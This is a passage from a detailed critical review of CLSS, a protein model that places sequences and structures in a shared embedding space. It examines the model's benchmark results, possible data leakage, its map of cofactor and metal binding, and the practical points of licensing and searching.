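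A gap could thus explain the two regions on ProTrek's map. But it wouldn't necessarily lower the agreement of neighbourhoods. Suppose that the structure embedding of every domain j is its sequence embedding plus the same shift v, so that tⱼ = sⱼ + v. The squared distance from the sequence of q to the structure of j is then

|s_q − tⱼ|² = |s_q − sⱼ|² + |v|² − 2v · (s_q − sⱼ).

The middle term is the same for every domain. If v is perpendicular to all the differences between sequences, the last term is zero, and the closest structures belong to exactly the same domains as the closest sequences. SeqAgree would then be 100 percent, however wide the gap. In *Is the Modality Gap a Bug or a Feature?*, Chowers, Barzelay and colleagues (2026) prove that contrastive training leads to such a constant, perpendicular gap under certain conditions. They also moved one modality towards the other in many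 image–text models and found no loss of accuracy, as expected if the gaps in real models are nearly perpendicular.

But even a slight tilt can reorder the neighbours. Suppose the shift has length 0.82 and two domains are both 0.3 from q, one at 80 degrees to the shift and the other in the opposite direction from q, at 100 degrees to the shift. The first two terms are the same for both domains, with |s_q − sⱼ|² equal to 0.09. The last term subtracts 0.085 for one domain and adds 0.085 for the other, so two equally close neighbours end up far apart in the ranking. For real models, *Decipher the Modality Gap in Multimodal Contrastive Learning* (2025) mentions two earlier attempts in which narrowing the gap after training sometimes made a model worse.

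The gap probably explains the separation on ProTrek's map but not most of its low agreement. An easy test would be to subtract the average sequence embedding from every sequence embedding, and the average structure embedding from every structure embedding, which removes any constant shift, whether tilted or not. If ProTrek's agreement then rose to the level of CLSS-full, the gap would fully explain the low agreement.

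If it didn't, there would be several other possible causes. Zhang and colleagues suggest that ProTrek's training objectives interfere with one another, because its encoders were trained on masked prediction and matching at the same time. They also criticise ProTrek for reducing structures to 3Di letters, which discards geometric detail. But they make the same criticism of ESM3's structure tokens, and CLSS works well with ESM3 as its structure encoder, so the use of tokens can't be the problem by itself. The written descriptions may also matter, because training on them brings together proteins with the same function even if their folds differ. The size of the embeddings may matter too, since neighbourhoods in CLSS became less coherent above 32 dimensions and ProTrek has 1,024. Retraining the small ProTrek on ECOD domains, once with descriptions and once without, would separate some of these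 causes at a modest cost.

### Similar sequences with different structures

Yanai and colleagues also examined domains that have similar sequences but whose structures differ in the shape or path of the chain. Such domains are rare, so averages over a whole dataset reveal little about them. This third collection contains 9,899 CATH domains from a list of such pairs by Peter Røgen. Yanai and colleagues call these domains metamorphic. Biologists usually reserve that word for a single protein that switches between folds, such as lymphotactin, whereas Røgen's pairs can also be two proteins with slightly different sequences.

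When two proteins have nearly the same sequence but different folds, the contrastive loss requires a few changed amino acids to move the sequence embedding far, although a network tends to give similar outputs for similar inputs. The network can in principle learn which of the differing positions determine the fold and give them enough influence on the average to move the whole embedding. The extreme case is the two engineered proteins that differ in a single amino acid, where that one difference would have to move the embedding from a region of helical bundles to a region of mixed folds.

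Identical sequences share a single point, so if their structures are a distance D apart, that point is at least D/2 from one of them, however long the model trains. The two structures also hardly ever compete directly, because in 80 epochs with minibatches of 180, only about one in 66 pairs of training domains would ever share a minibatch. Instead, training pulls the sequence towards one structure in some steps and towards the other in different steps. If one fold is much more common in the data, the sequence will end up near that one, and the rarer fold will be misplaced.

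If both structures are equally common and have a dot product of 0, the sequence should lie halfway between them, 0.77 from each, like the shared fragments discussed earlier. This is a poor position on a map, but a search for structures from this sequence could still return both folds near the top of the list, provided that no other family occupies the space between them. In 32 dimensions, only about one in half a million randomly placed points would be as close to the sequence as its two structures are.

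Despite these difficulties, CLSS produced broadly similar sequence and structure maps of Røgen's domains, and both maps grouped domains with the same architecture. The groups were much less distinct in the other models' maps. When mapped together with the larger CATH collection, Røgen's domains were spread over different regions instead of forming their own cluster.

Yanai and colleagues describe this as robust co-embedding, but the maps don't support a claim that strong. Two domains with different topologies can have the same architecture, and for such a pair the map would look right even if the model had put both sequences in the same place. The informative measure is how often a sequence lies closer to its own structure than to the other domain's. A model that couldn't tell the two domains apart would be right half the time, and the main text doesn't report how often CLSS is right.

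Memorisation could also explain part of the success. ECOD covers the same measured structures as CATH, so CLSS probably trained on many of Røgen's domains. It could have learned the positions of some of them individually, without learning what makes similar sequences fold differently. Testing CLSS on pairs in which neither domain nor any close relative was in the training data would show whether it has learned a general rule.

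## How well distances match expert classifications

CLSS-full gives a domain's sequence and structure mostly the same neighbours, but these could still be wrong, so Yanai and colleagues checked the embeddings against ECOD, CATH and SCOP, databases in which experts and their programs group domains by structure and descent. They compared the distance between two domains' embeddings with how closely the domains are grouped in the databases, and separately predicted a domain's label from its nearest neighbours.

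### Distances at each level of the hierarchy

The distance test used the same ECOD and CATH domains as the joint maps, but the team measured distances in each model's full embedding space, without t-SNE. They sorted domain pairs by the narrowest group that contains both domains. In ECOD, the methyltransferase described earlier and a Rossmann domain share an H-group, which puts them in the closest category plotted in the paper. Two domains that share only an architecture fall in a much looser category, and an all-α domain paired with an all-β domain falls in the loosest. The 31,696 ECOD domains form about 502 million pairs. For each category, the team estimated the distribution of distances by replacing every distance with a small bell curve and adding up the curves.

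In both versions of CLSS, pairs from the same H-group were closest, and distances increased with each broader level of the hierarchy. The CATH domains showed the same pattern. The results were almost the same whether the distances came from sequences or from structures.

CLSS was trained without labels, so it didn't learn this order from the databases. Some agreement was to be expected, however, because ECOD's makers grouped proteins by comparing sequences and structures, and CLSS learned from the same kinds of data. The test shows that the distances reflect what experts count as similar, but it isn't independent evidence that the experts are right.

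Even if the categories come in the right order, they may overlap so much that a single distance reveals little. The team measured the separation with the Jensen–Shannon divergence. For two distributions P and Q with the average M = (P + Q)/2, it is

JSD(P, Q) = ½ Σ P log₂(P/M) + ½ Σ Q log₂(Q/M),

where the sums run over all possible distances. The result is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they don't overlap at all. It equals the average number of bits that one distance reveals about a pair's category, if both categories are equally likely beforehand.

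In an invented example, 60 percent of the pairs from the same H-group are close together, 30 percent are at a medium distance and 10 percent are far apart. For pairs that share only an architecture, the figures are 10, 30 and 60 percent. The average distribution is then 35, 30 and 35 percent, and the first sum is

0.6 × log₂(0.6/0.35) + 0.3 × log₂(0.3/0.3) + 0.1 × log₂(0.1/0.35) = 0.29.

The second sum is the same by symmetry, so the divergence is 0.29. Someone who guessed the category from the distance would be right 75 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent without the distance.

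The divergence doesn't change if all distances are stretched or squeezed in the same way, so it allows a fair comparison between distances computed from CLSS's 32 numbers and those from ProTrek's 1,024. By this measure, CLSS-full separated the levels better than any other model, for both sequences and structures. However, the divergence would be just as high if related proteins were further apart than unrelated ones, so it is meaningful only alongside the order of the categories.

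A high divergence also doesn't mean that two nearby domains are probably related, because unrelated pairs are far more numerous. Suppose that 90 percent of the pairs within an X-group lie below some distance, and only 2 percent of the other pairs do. The divergence between the two sets of distances would be high, at 0.69. But if the 109 X-groups in the ECOD set were equally large, only 0.9 percent of all pairs would share one, and about 29 percent of the pairs below that distance would come from the same X-group. Anyone using the map to infer that two domains are related needs this last percentage, which depends on how common related pairs are in the collection.

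### A check against structural alignment

The team also compared the distances with a measure that involves no expert judgement. TM-align, a program by Yang Zhang and Jeffrey Skolnick, superimposes two structures without being told which residues correspond. It starts from several rough guesses, for instance by matching helices with helices and strands with strands. It then superimposes the matched residues, looks for a better matching given that superposition, and repeats both steps until nothing changes. The quality of the final match is the TM-score,

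TM = (1/L) Σ 1/(1 + (dᵢ/d₀)²),

where L is the length of one of the proteins, dᵢ is the distance between the i-th pair of matched residues, and d₀ = 1.24 × ∛(L − 15) − 1.8 ångströms. The constant d₀ makes scores comparable between short and long proteins. For a protein of 120 residues it is 4.05 ångströms. If 90 of the 120 residues have a partner and each lies 2 ångströms from it, the score is (90/120) × 0.80 = 0.60.

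The team took precomputed TM-align scores from ProteinShake, a software package with datasets and tests for models of protein structure. They sorted pairs from a set of 993 domains by score and plotted the distances as before. Sequence and structure inputs again gave nearly identical distributions, but the main text gives no figure for how closely the distances follow the scores. A rank correlation would be a natural choice, since ProteinShake uses one for its own similarity task. Kucera, Oliver and colleagues report correlations of 0.60 to 0.65 in *ProteinShake* for three simple networks they trained to predict a related similarity score.

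Kucera and colleagues describe this collection as 1,000 randomly chosen single-chain proteins, so some of the 993 "domains" probably contain several domains. CLSS averages over the whole input, so it places a two-domain chain somewhere between the positions of its two domains. Yanai and colleagues recommend cutting chains into domains before using the model. Uncut chains make this check somewhat harder than the tests with ECOD and CATH.

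### Predicting SCOP labels from neighbours

The second test uses another ProteinShake collection, 10,066 proteins with SCOP labels. For each model, the team predicted a label at four levels (family, superfamily, fold and class) in the following way:

1. They computed the embeddings of all the proteins, from sequences or from structures.
2. For each test protein, they found the k nearest neighbours among the benchmark's training proteins.
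3. They predicted the label of the test protein from the labels of these neighbours.
4. They chose the k that worked best on a separate validation set, and reported the share of correct predictions on the test set.

The models get no further training in this procedure, so the scores depend on the embeddings alone.

Families are the hardest level to predict because there are so many of them. The code for the ProteinShake task lists 3,042 families, with an average of about 3.3 proteins each. A family with no member in the training set can't be predicted, however good the embedding is. If 1,000 of the families had only one member, about 10 percent of the test proteins in a random split would be impossible to classify correctly. Classes are much easier to predict because the proportions of helix and strand largely determine them.

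ProteinShake divides the proteins into training, validation and test sets in three ways. The random split can put close relatives in different sets. The sequence split keeps proteins with similar sequences in the same set, and the structure split does this for proteins with similar structures. The table gives the accuracy in percent for the random, sequence and structure splits, in that order.

| Input | Model | Family | Superfamily | Fold | Class |
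|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sequence | CLSS-full | 71 / 75 / 82 | 80 / 84 / 89 | 82 / 86 / 91 | 93 / 95 / 96 |
| Sequence | CLSS-sub | 59 / 63 / 73 | 68 / 73 / 79 | 72 / 76 / 83 | 89 / 93 / 95 |
| Sequence | ESM-2 | 64 / 66 / 69 | 73 / 73 / 80 | 75 / 74 / 81 | 87 / 88 / 90 |
| Sequence | ESM3 | 66 / 68 / 73 | 74 / 77 / 82 | 76 / 79 / 84 | 88 / 90 / 93 |
| Sequence | ProstT5 | 73 / 75 / 77 | 81 / 84 / 86 | 82 / 86 / 87 | 93 / 94 / 93 |
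| Sequence | ProTrek | 71 / 71 / 70 | 76 / 77 / 75 | 78 / 78 / 76 | 89 / 90 / 84 |
| Structure | CLSS-full | 73 / 76 / 82 | 83 / 87 / 88 | 86 / 88 / 91 | 95 / 96 / 96 |
| Structure | CLSS-sub | 69 / 71 / 75 | 78 / 81 / 83 | 81 / 84 / 85 | 92 / 95 / 95 |
| Structure | ESM3 | 63 / 65 / 70 | 74 / 76 / 80 | 76 / 77 / 82 | 89 / 90 / 92 |
| Structure | ProstT5 | 69 / 72 / 75 | 78 / 82 / 85 | 81 / 85 / 86 | 90 / 93 / 95 |
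| Structure | ProTrek | 65 / 70 / 72 | 74 / 77 / 80 | 77 / 79 / 81 | 90 / 91 / 91 |

With structures as input, CLSS-full has the highest score in all 12 comparisons. With sequences as input, it scores 6 to 13 percentage points higher in all 12 than ESM-2, the model from which its sequence encoder started.

The results with sequences are much closer against ProstT5. CLSS-full scores higher in five comparisons, the same in five and lower in two. Both lower scores are on the random split, where CLSS-full gets 71 percent against ProstT5's 73 for families and 80 against 81 for superfamilies. Differences this small may be due to chance. ProteinShake's code for custom tasks puts a tenth of the proteins in the test set, and if the ready-made splits do the same, there are about 1,000 test proteins. If 10 percent of them were classified correctly by only one of the two models, the standard error of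 the difference would be about 1 point. On the structure split, CLSS-full leads by 3 to 5 points, which is harder to attribute to chance.

CLSS-sub does worse with sequences, scoring below ESM-2 in five of the 12 comparisons and below ProstT5 in 11. Training on fragments evidently removed much of the benefit that the structures had added.

The PNAS abstract states that the CLSS representations "outperform those generated by alternative state-of-the-art PLMs" (protein language models) in classification. This is accurate for CLSS-full with structures, too strong for CLSS-full with sequences, which is better described as tied with ProstT5, and wrong for CLSS-sub with sequences. The body of the paper makes a weaker claim in one place, calling CLSS "a top performer". The abstract of the 2025 preprint, which PyPI reproduces, does not claim that CLSS outperforms other models.

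A tie is still a good result for a model as small as CLSS. ProstT5 has 3 billion parameters, more than 80 times as many as the CLSS sequence encoder, and CLSS represents each protein with only 32 numbers.

### Where the gain over the parent models comes from

Yanai and colleagues attribute the gains over ESM-2 and ESM3 to the joint training on sequences and structures. This explanation has to be more specific for the structure embedding, which is 4 to 12 points more accurate than ESM3's averages even though it can't contain any information that they lack. Its 32 numbers are computed from those averages using only a linear layer and a rescaling.

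CLSS gives better distances than the raw averages, in which directions that vary more count for more, even if they have little to do with a protein's fold or family. The linear layer learned to shrink those directions and keep the ones that help to match a structure with its sequence. This improves results on a nearest-neighbour test, which uses distances as they are. It is the right test for a map, since a map consists of distances. But the gain over ESM3 doesn't mean that CLSS contains more information about structure than ESM3 does.

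The same effect probably accounts for part of the gain over ESM-2. Contrastive training works directly on distances, whereas masked prediction never required the distances between ESM-2's averages to be useful. To find out how much the structures contributed, the team could train a model of the same design without them, for instance by matching two random pieces of the same sequence. If that model performed nearly as well as CLSS-full, most of the gain would be due to the training method, not the structures.

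### Why the random split gives the lowest scores

Oddly, the random split gives the lowest score at every level in both versions of CLSS, and the structure split gives the highest or ties for it. Most of the other models show the same tendency, with ProTrek's sequence scores as the main exception. The random split is normally the easiest, because a test protein may have a near-copy in the training set. Kucera and colleagues found that models generally did worse on the sequence split than on the random one, and worse still on the structure split. They recommend using the structure split when in doubt.

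The way the splits were made may explain this. The release code, BorgwardtLab's *proteinshake_release* (2023), uses the program CD-HIT to group similar sequences and Foldseek to find similar structures. To build the structure-based test set, the code picks a protein at random, adds every protein whose similarity to it meets a threshold, and repeats until the set is large enough. The default threshold is 70 percent, and similarity between structures is measured by how well distances between nearby atoms agree.

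This procedure favours large groups. In a set of 1,000 proteins, for example, 500 might resemble no other and 500 might form ten groups of 50. Half of a random test set would come from the groups. But if all the relatives of each drawn protein are added too, half the draws add one protein and the other half add 50, so about 98 percent of the test set comes from the groups. A large SCOP family may consist of several groups, and those left in the training set provide plenty of examples of that family. Proteins from very small families, which are often impossible to predict, become rare in the test set.

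But this can't be the whole explanation, because ProteinShake's own three networks were tested on the same splits and all did worst on the structure split, the reverse of the order for CLSS. According to the appendix of *ProteinShake*, the best network scored 50 percent on both the random and sequence splits of the SCOP task and 42 percent on the structure split. The two weaker networks fell from 29 to 19 percent and from 34 to 24 percent between the random and structure splits.

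Two opposing effects could reconcile these results. Removing close relatives from the training set makes the task harder, while a test set full of large families makes it easier. ProteinShake's networks learned to identify families mainly from the benchmark's own training proteins, so losing close relatives would greatly reduce their performance. The embeddings in the CLSS comparison come from models already trained on far larger collections, and may capture more distant relationships well enough for the larger families to help. Nobody has tested this explanation. An easy first step would be to count how many test proteins have a family member in the training set under each split.

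A labelling error in the published table could also explain the odd order. If the "random" and "structure" labels were swapped by mistake, correcting them would make the scores fall in the usual order, from random to sequence to structure. There is no direct evidence of such an error, but it would matter for the comparison with ProstT5. Four of CLSS-full's five wins with sequences are on the split labelled "structure" and both of its losses are on the one labelled "random", so correcting the labels would move the losses to the structure split, the hardest of the three.

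Comparisons between models on the same split are valid either way, because every model was tested on the same proteins. But the high scores on the structure split are weak evidence that CLSS works well on unfamiliar structures.

### Test proteins that resemble training proteins

All three splits separate the benchmark's test proteins from its training proteins, but not from the 950,000 domains on which CLSS had trained. As in the test on fragments, CLSS had probably trained on about half of the test proteins. If ECOD holds three near-identical versions of a protein, the chance that CLSS trained on at least one is 7 in 8.

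Yanai and colleagues reply, correctly, that the model never had access to labels, so labels can't have leaked into the tests. This rules out the worst case, in which a model repeats memorised answers. But training on the test proteins can help a model even without their labels. If CLSS has learned to place a particular sequence next to its structure, that sequence will sit among its structural relatives and get the right label, even if the model couldn't have placed an unfamiliar member of the family. *Revealing data leakage in protein interaction benchmarks* documents the general risk for a different task. It found that the usual ways of splitting data on protein complexes leave major leakage, which can make models look better at generalising than they are.

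The team argued earlier that a map needs an exhaustive training sample, and they add that ESM3, ProstT5 and ProTrek were also trained on such samples. This makes the comparison less one-sided, but it doesn't show how accurate any of the models would be on new proteins.

Yanai and colleagues did look for similarities between the two sets by searching the training and validation sequences with BLAST, a standard program for finding similar sequences, using ProteinShake's proteins as queries. For each protein they recorded the best match, the percentage of identical residues and the length of the matching part. But they show the resulting distribution only for the 993 proteins of the TM-align check, not for the 10,066 used for the table of scores, and they don't relate similarity to accuracy. Reporting the accuracy separately for test proteins with close, distant and no matches would address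 the objection better. Retraining without the benchmark's proteins and their relatives would address it fully, and CLSS takes little enough computation to make this practical.

Memorisation is unlikely to explain the gains with structures. Training changed only one part of the structure side, a linear layer with 49,152 weights, or about one for every 19 training domains. This layer is too small to store each domain's position, and it applies the same weights to every protein. The sequence encoder is much larger and could have memorised more, so the gains over ESM-2 are weaker evidence of how CLSS would perform on unfamiliar proteins.

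ECOD also entered the training through the start and end of each domain. These boundaries contain some expert knowledge, because ECOD's programs place them partly by comparing a protein with relatives that curators have already classified. Members of a family therefore tend to be cut at matching points, which makes their averages more alike. Yanai and colleagues list this dependence on ECOD boundaries as a limitation and advise using CLSS on domains defined by them. The dependence can't be the main reason for the results, since the distances also followed the hierarchy of CATH, whose boundaries often differ from ECOD's. Shifting the boundaries of the test domains by 10 or 20 residues and measuring the loss of accuracy would show how sensitive the model is to them.

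### Models and tools missing from the comparison

The ESM-2 model in the table is the small one from which CLSS started. Comparing CLSS with it shows what the extra training added, but not whether CLSS is the best available tool. In *Endowing Protein Language Models with Structural Knowledge*, Chen, Hartout and colleagues (2024) trained a linear classifier on ESM-2 embeddings and got 79 percent right on ProteinShake's SCOP task with the structure split. If they used the benchmark's default labels, which are families, this is close to the 82 percent of CLSS-full and well above the 69 percent of the small ESM-2 with nearest neighbours.

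The figures aren't directly comparable. A trained classifier can give more weight to useful directions, as the linear layer in CLSS does, but a nearest-neighbour search can't. Chen and colleagues also combined the averages from every layer of the network and used models of up to 650 million parameters, with the larger ones doing better on most tasks. Their result suggests that ESM-2, without any training on structures, contains much of the information needed to recognise a family. Testing CLSS and several sizes of ESM-2 with both a trained classifier and a nearest-neighbour search would separate the effect of the embeddings from that of the classification method.

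Even much simpler descriptions can do well when there are few groups to tell apart. In *Protein structural superfamily classification using hand-crafted and language model features*, Machingal, Busi and colleagues trained linear classifiers to recognise 45 CATH superfamilies. They scored each classifier by averaging the share of members it accepted and the share of non-members it rejected, so guessing would score 50 percent. Classifiers using embeddings from ProtBERT, an older language model, scored 90 to 99 percent. Those using a hand-made description of which residues touch and how far apart they are in the chain scored about 88 percent. High accuracy on broad labels such as SCOP's classes is therefore not strong evidence for a particular model.

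The table also omits the newer language model ESMC and, more seriously, alignment programs. A biologist would normally use Foldseek to search with a new structure, and BLAST or a profile search for a new sequence. Either search can predict a label as the embeddings do, by copying it from the best matches in the training set. If Foldseek labelled 90 percent of the families correctly, CLSS might still be useful for its speed and its map, but not for its accuracy. If Foldseek did worse than CLSS, that would support the embeddings much more strongly than a comparison with other language models can.

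TEDBench, a newer benchmark introduced in *Protein Fold Classification at Scale* (Chen, 2026), could help fill this gap. It is a large-scale test of fold classification on AlphaFold structures, with a separate test on measured structures from CATH. Running CLSS and Foldseek on both tests would show how CLSS's embeddings compare with Foldseek's alignments.

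## What the map shows, and how to use it

Distances in CLSS broadly follow the experts' groupings, so its map can be used as a background for plotting other facts about proteins. Yanai and colleagues coloured the map by whether the domains bind organic cofactors, DNA or RNA, or metals.

### How the team assigned the colours

The coloured map shows sequence embeddings of ECOD's F40 set, which is filtered at about 40 percent sequence identity. The set comes from version 291, which ECOD's *Evolutionary Classification of Protein Domains* describes as the last to contain only measured structures. Measured structures are necessary here because an AlphaFold2 prediction contains only the protein chain, without anything bound to it.

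ECOD's data file lists the ligands of each domain, meaning the small molecules and ions found with it. The team counted a metal or cofactor as bound if it lay within 4 ångströms of the domain. Atoms joined by a hydrogen bond are about 3 ångströms apart, so this cutoff mostly admits direct contacts. But a cofactor in a cleft between two domains can count as bound to both, even if one does nearly all the binding.

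The team also grouped different forms of the same cofactor, such as ATP with ADP, and coenzyme A with acetyl-CoA. The ATP group includes synthetic versions that enzymes can't break down. Crystallographers often use these because an enzyme may consume real ATP while the crystal grows. Without the grouping, the same binding site could get different colours depending on how a laboratory prepared the crystal.

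To find domains that bind DNA or RNA, the team checked the full structure files for any domain atom within 4 ångströms of a nucleic acid. Fewer than 5 percent of the ligand-binding domains bind two or more ligands of the same type, such as two metals, and the team coloured each of these domains for only one of its ligands.

### Cofactors, nucleic acids and metals

Organic cofactors are very common among α/β and α+β domains, much less common among α-rich domains and very rare among β-rich ones. The α/β and α+β domains lie mostly on one side of the map and the others on the opposite side, so cofactor binding splits the map roughly in two. The main text gives no percentages for the classes, so readers have to judge the strength of the split by eye. The t-SNE layout could affect where the classes sit relative to each other, but not how often they bind cofactors.

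DNA- and RNA-binding domains also occupy restricted regions, but these correspond less clearly to particular kinds of structure. The regions are mostly separate from those of cofactor-binding domains, and Yanai and colleagues infer that binding nucleic acids and binding cofactors probably favour different folds. The two sets of regions partly overlap among the P-loop NTPases and Rossmann domains. This is unsurprising for P-loop NTPases, which include many helicases, enzymes that use ATP to separate the strands of DNA or RNA.

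Metals appear sparsely across almost the whole map, with a few local concentrations:

- Zinc is common in a cluster of several X-groups whose domains have few helices or strands. Domains this small often have too little oily core to hold them together, and a zinc ion gripped by cysteines and histidines does the job instead.
- Magnesium is common among the P-loop NTPases, which have a magnesium ion in their active site.
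- Copper is common among the cupredoxins, small proteins that carry electrons.

The magnesium and copper results confirm what biochemists already knew, so they are useful mainly as checks on the method. The zinc result shows more about how CLSS organises domains. Another cluster near the zinc cluster has equally few helices and strands but no strong association with zinc. Yanai and colleagues suggest that the model placed the two together because both have little regular structure, and then separated them by features associated with zinc binding. The spacing of the cysteines is a likely example of such a feature, since the sequence encoder receives every amino acid.

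### What the structures may miss

A protein may bind a cofactor even if its measured structure lacks one. The cofactor may have been lost during purification, or the laboratory may have left it out. Thinning the set can hide more cofactors. If the structure chosen to represent a group of similar domains has no cofactor, its point on the map stays uncoloured, even if a near-identical domain was crystallised with one.

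Such gaps lower all the counts, but they distort the comparison between classes only if they are more common in some classes than others. That is plausible, because researchers studying a metabolic enzyme usually want to see its active site occupied, while those studying an antibody have no cofactor to add.

Suppose, as an invented example, that 40 percent of α/β structures contain a cofactor, compared with 20 percent of all-α structures and 2 percent of all-β structures. For this bias alone to explain the differences, laboratories would have to capture bound cofactors twice as often in α/β domains as in all-α domains, and 20 times as often as in all-β domains. A factor of two is possible, but 20 is hard to believe. The rarity of cofactors among β-rich domains is therefore probably real, while the difference between α/β and α-rich domains is less certain without the actual percentages.

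For metals, the bias may be in the opposite direction. Crystallisation solutions often contain metal salts, whose ions can stick to a protein that doesn't use them in the cell. These accidental contacts may explain some of the wide spread of metals. Counting only ions that touch at least three residues of the domain would remove many such contacts.

The nucleic acid results have a different weakness. For most proteins, a laboratory has to add DNA or RNA to get a structure that includes it, so many binding domains will be uncoloured. But ribosomes contain dozens of proteins packed against RNA, so nearly every domain in a ribosome structure will count as RNA-binding. This could make RNA binding look less tied to particular folds than it would in a more even sample.

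### Chemistry or history

Yanai and colleagues suggest that α/β and α+β folds may be inherently better at binding cofactors, because of the β-α-β unit of strand, helix and strand. They point in particular to the start of the helix and the loop before it. There are two reasons why this spot suits phosphate, which ATP, NAD(P) and coenzyme A all contain:

- In an α-helix, the NH group of each residue's backbone bonds with the oxygen of the residue four places earlier. The first few NH groups in the helix have no such partner, so they are free to bond with a phosphate.
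- The small electric charges along the backbone line up in a helix and make its starting end slightly positive, which attracts negatively charged phosphate.

Longo also suggests that α/β proteins may be so prominent in metabolism because they are unusually good at holding phosphate. This suggestion appears in ELSI's *New model uses metabolic reactions to predict the structures and functions* (2026), a press release about a separate study that dates α/β enzymes as the earliest.

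This explains why β-rich domains, which have hardly any helices, bind few cofactors. But all-α domains have plenty of helix starts, so the explanation must also involve how the helices are arranged. In a typical α/β domain, the strands run parallel and the helices run back between them. The loops that lead from a strand into a helix therefore all lie along the same edge of the sheet, where several can hold one cofactor. In a simple helix bundle, neighbouring helices usually run in opposite directions, so their starts are at opposite ends.

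Phosphate binding at a helix can't explain every case. Protein kinases, which are α+β, hold the phosphates of ATP with a glycine-rich loop between two strands. SAM, the cofactor of the methyltransferases in the ECOD example, has no phosphate.

The alternative is that a few early domains started binding cofactors and then multiplied through gene duplication. Their descendants would bind cofactors today even if other folds could have done it just as well. Some evidence fits this view. *Coenzyme-protein interactions since early life* cites earlier work that traced ancient cofactors to a small number of very old folds, including the P-loop NTPases, the Rossmann fold and the α/β barrel. The list also includes the OB fold, a barrel of β-strands, so β-rich folds were apparently not excluded from the start.

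The map isn't enough to choose between these explanations because its points are domains, not independent origins. A thousand cofactor-binding domains could come from five ancestors or from two hundred. Thinning the set to 40 percent sequence identity removes near-copies but still leaves many members of large families. Counting ECOD groups instead of domains would help. If cofactor binding is common in many small, apparently unrelated α/β groups, it probably arose many times, and chemistry is the better explanation. If most of the cofactor-binding domains belong to a few large groups, the history of those groups could be enough to explain the pattern. The count would still be uncertain because P-loop NTPases and Rossmann enzymes may share a β-α-β ancestor, although ECOD puts them in different X-groups.

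The two explanations are also compatible. Chemistry may have determined which early domains took up cofactors, and later duplication may have determined how many such domains exist now. Yanai and colleagues favour chemistry but say that historical explanations can't be ruled out, and the evidence doesn't support a stronger conclusion.

### What the map adds

Researchers knew before CLSS that α/β folds are important in metabolism. Yanai and colleagues cite several earlier works on this, including a 2021 article in which Medvedev and colleagues call Rossmann-like proteins "a fifth of the protein world". On Osadchy and Kolodny's 2011 map, a region of mostly α/β domains had an unusually wide variety of functions.

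Anyone could also find the main split without a neural network, by counting how many domains of each structure class in ECOD's file contain a cofactor. Yanai and colleagues claim only that the map brings a known preference "into sharp focus", which is fair. The map is more useful for patterns that cut across the existing groups or divide them, such as the two neighbouring clusters with and without zinc.

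To test how much the coordinates add, one could predict whether a domain binds a cofactor from its nearest neighbours in the 32-dimensional space, and compare the accuracy with that of a prediction from its structure class or X-group alone. If the neighbours did no better than the X-group, the map would be little more than a convenient display of ECOD's classification, at least for this purpose.

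### The public viewer

Anyone can explore a larger map in the team's CLSS viewer, which runs in a web browser. It shows about 1.81 million domains, nearly all the domains in version 292 of ECOD, which includes AlphaFold2 predictions. The team repaired or replaced many faulty structure files and had to leave out only 95 domains.

Users can search by domain identifier (e.g. e6tjeA1), ECOD group number (e.g. 207.1) or part of a name (e.g. "lectin"). Selecting an area of the map lists its domains with their ECOD classifications and map coordinates. Users can download this list as a CSV file, or copy the page's address to share the selection.

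The map's coordinates come from t-SNE, so the domains nearest to a point on the screen aren't always the nearest in the full embedding space. t-SNE also has no formula for adding a new point, so to place a new protein, a user has to compute its embedding and make a new map. The number of points in an area partly reflects how often laboratories have studied the proteins there, because this collection wasn't thinned like the one used for the cofactor map. The viewer uses ECOD version 292, so it lacks any domains added in later releases, such as version 294.1 from March 2026.

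### Code, weights and licences

The team deposited its code on GitHub on 22 May 2026. The software is also on PyPI as clss-model and installs with a single command. It comes with example scripts for computing embeddings, training a model from scratch and producing an interactive map from a user's own sequence and structure files. The training domains are also available, so other groups can repeat the work or retrain the model on different data.

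The trained weights are on Hugging Face. Users should check which file they have, because all the weights available in January 2026 came from training on random segments, and CLSS-full was added later. CLSS-full is the better choice for whole domains, while CLSS-sub is necessary for fragments.

The code has an Apache 2.0 licence, which allows commercial use, but the model card tells users to check the terms of the third-party models that CLSS depends on. The terms for ESM3 have changed. EvolutionaryScale's *Model Card for esm3-sm-open-v1* originally allowed only non-commercial use. The ESM models later moved to Biohub, and in May 2026 a copy of Biohub's *Model Card for esm3-sm-open-v1* still showed non-commercial terms, although it also listed the permissive MIT licence. The older terms covered derivative works and prohibited offering the model's outputs as a service, so a company could have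 had trouble using the structure side of CLSS.

By August 2026, Biohub's card no longer listed the restrictions, only the MIT licence. EvolutionaryScale also says the ESM3-open weights and source code are available under that licence. The licence permits commercial use and mainly requires copies to keep the copyright and licence notice. A company that downloaded ESM3 under the old terms would be better off getting a current copy.

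According to the same card, CLSS's structure embeddings may be less reliable for viral proteins. CLSS keeps ESM3 frozen, and ESM3's developers removed data related to viruses from its training set for safety reasons, along with some proteins from organisms on a US government list of dangerous agents. Comparing CLSS's accuracy on viral and non-viral domains from the same families would show whether this matters in practice.

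### Looking up a protein

Suppose a researcher wants to find domains similar to those of Src, the signalling protein from the introduction. The human version has 536 residues. About 47 percent of them are in the enzymatic domain, 18 percent in SH2 and 12 percent in SH3, and the rest are in linkers and flexible ends. The enzymatic domain would dominate an embedding of the whole chain, so the researcher should work with one domain at a time:

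1. Find the domain boundaries. ECOD's website accepts a protein's accession number or a sequence, and lists the boundaries if it holds the protein or a close relative. For an unfamiliar protein, the researcher can run a program that predicts domains from an AlphaFold2 structure.
2. Compute the embedding of each domain with CLSS-full. The sequence is enough, but a structure, if there is one, gives a useful second embedding.
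3. Compute embeddings for a reference collection, such as all the domains in ECOD. This needs doing only once.
4. Take the dot product of the query with every reference embedding, and list the domains with the highest values. If both kinds of input are available, search with each and compare the lists. Little overlap is a warning that the domain may be hard for CLSS to place.
5. Align the best hits with the query. A profile search can test whether the sequences are related, and TM-align or Foldseek can test whether the structures superimpose.

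The last step matters because a dot product has no E-value, so a researcher can't tell from a score of 0.9 how many unrelated domains would score as high by chance. The researcher could estimate this from ECOD by checking, for many known domains, what share of the hits above 0.9 belong to the same H-group as the domain searched. That share would differ between families and be a less reliable guide for a protein unlike anything in ECOD. An alignment also shows which residues correspond, so the researcher can see whether the two domains share a binding site or only a general shape.

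Searching is fast because the embeddings are small. The whole reference collection takes up about 230 megabytes, which fits easily in a laptop's memory, while ESM3's averaged embeddings would need 11 gigabytes. A laptop can compare one query with all 1.81 million domains in well under a second, because this takes about 58 million multiplications, compared with 2.8 billion for the longer ESM3 vectors.

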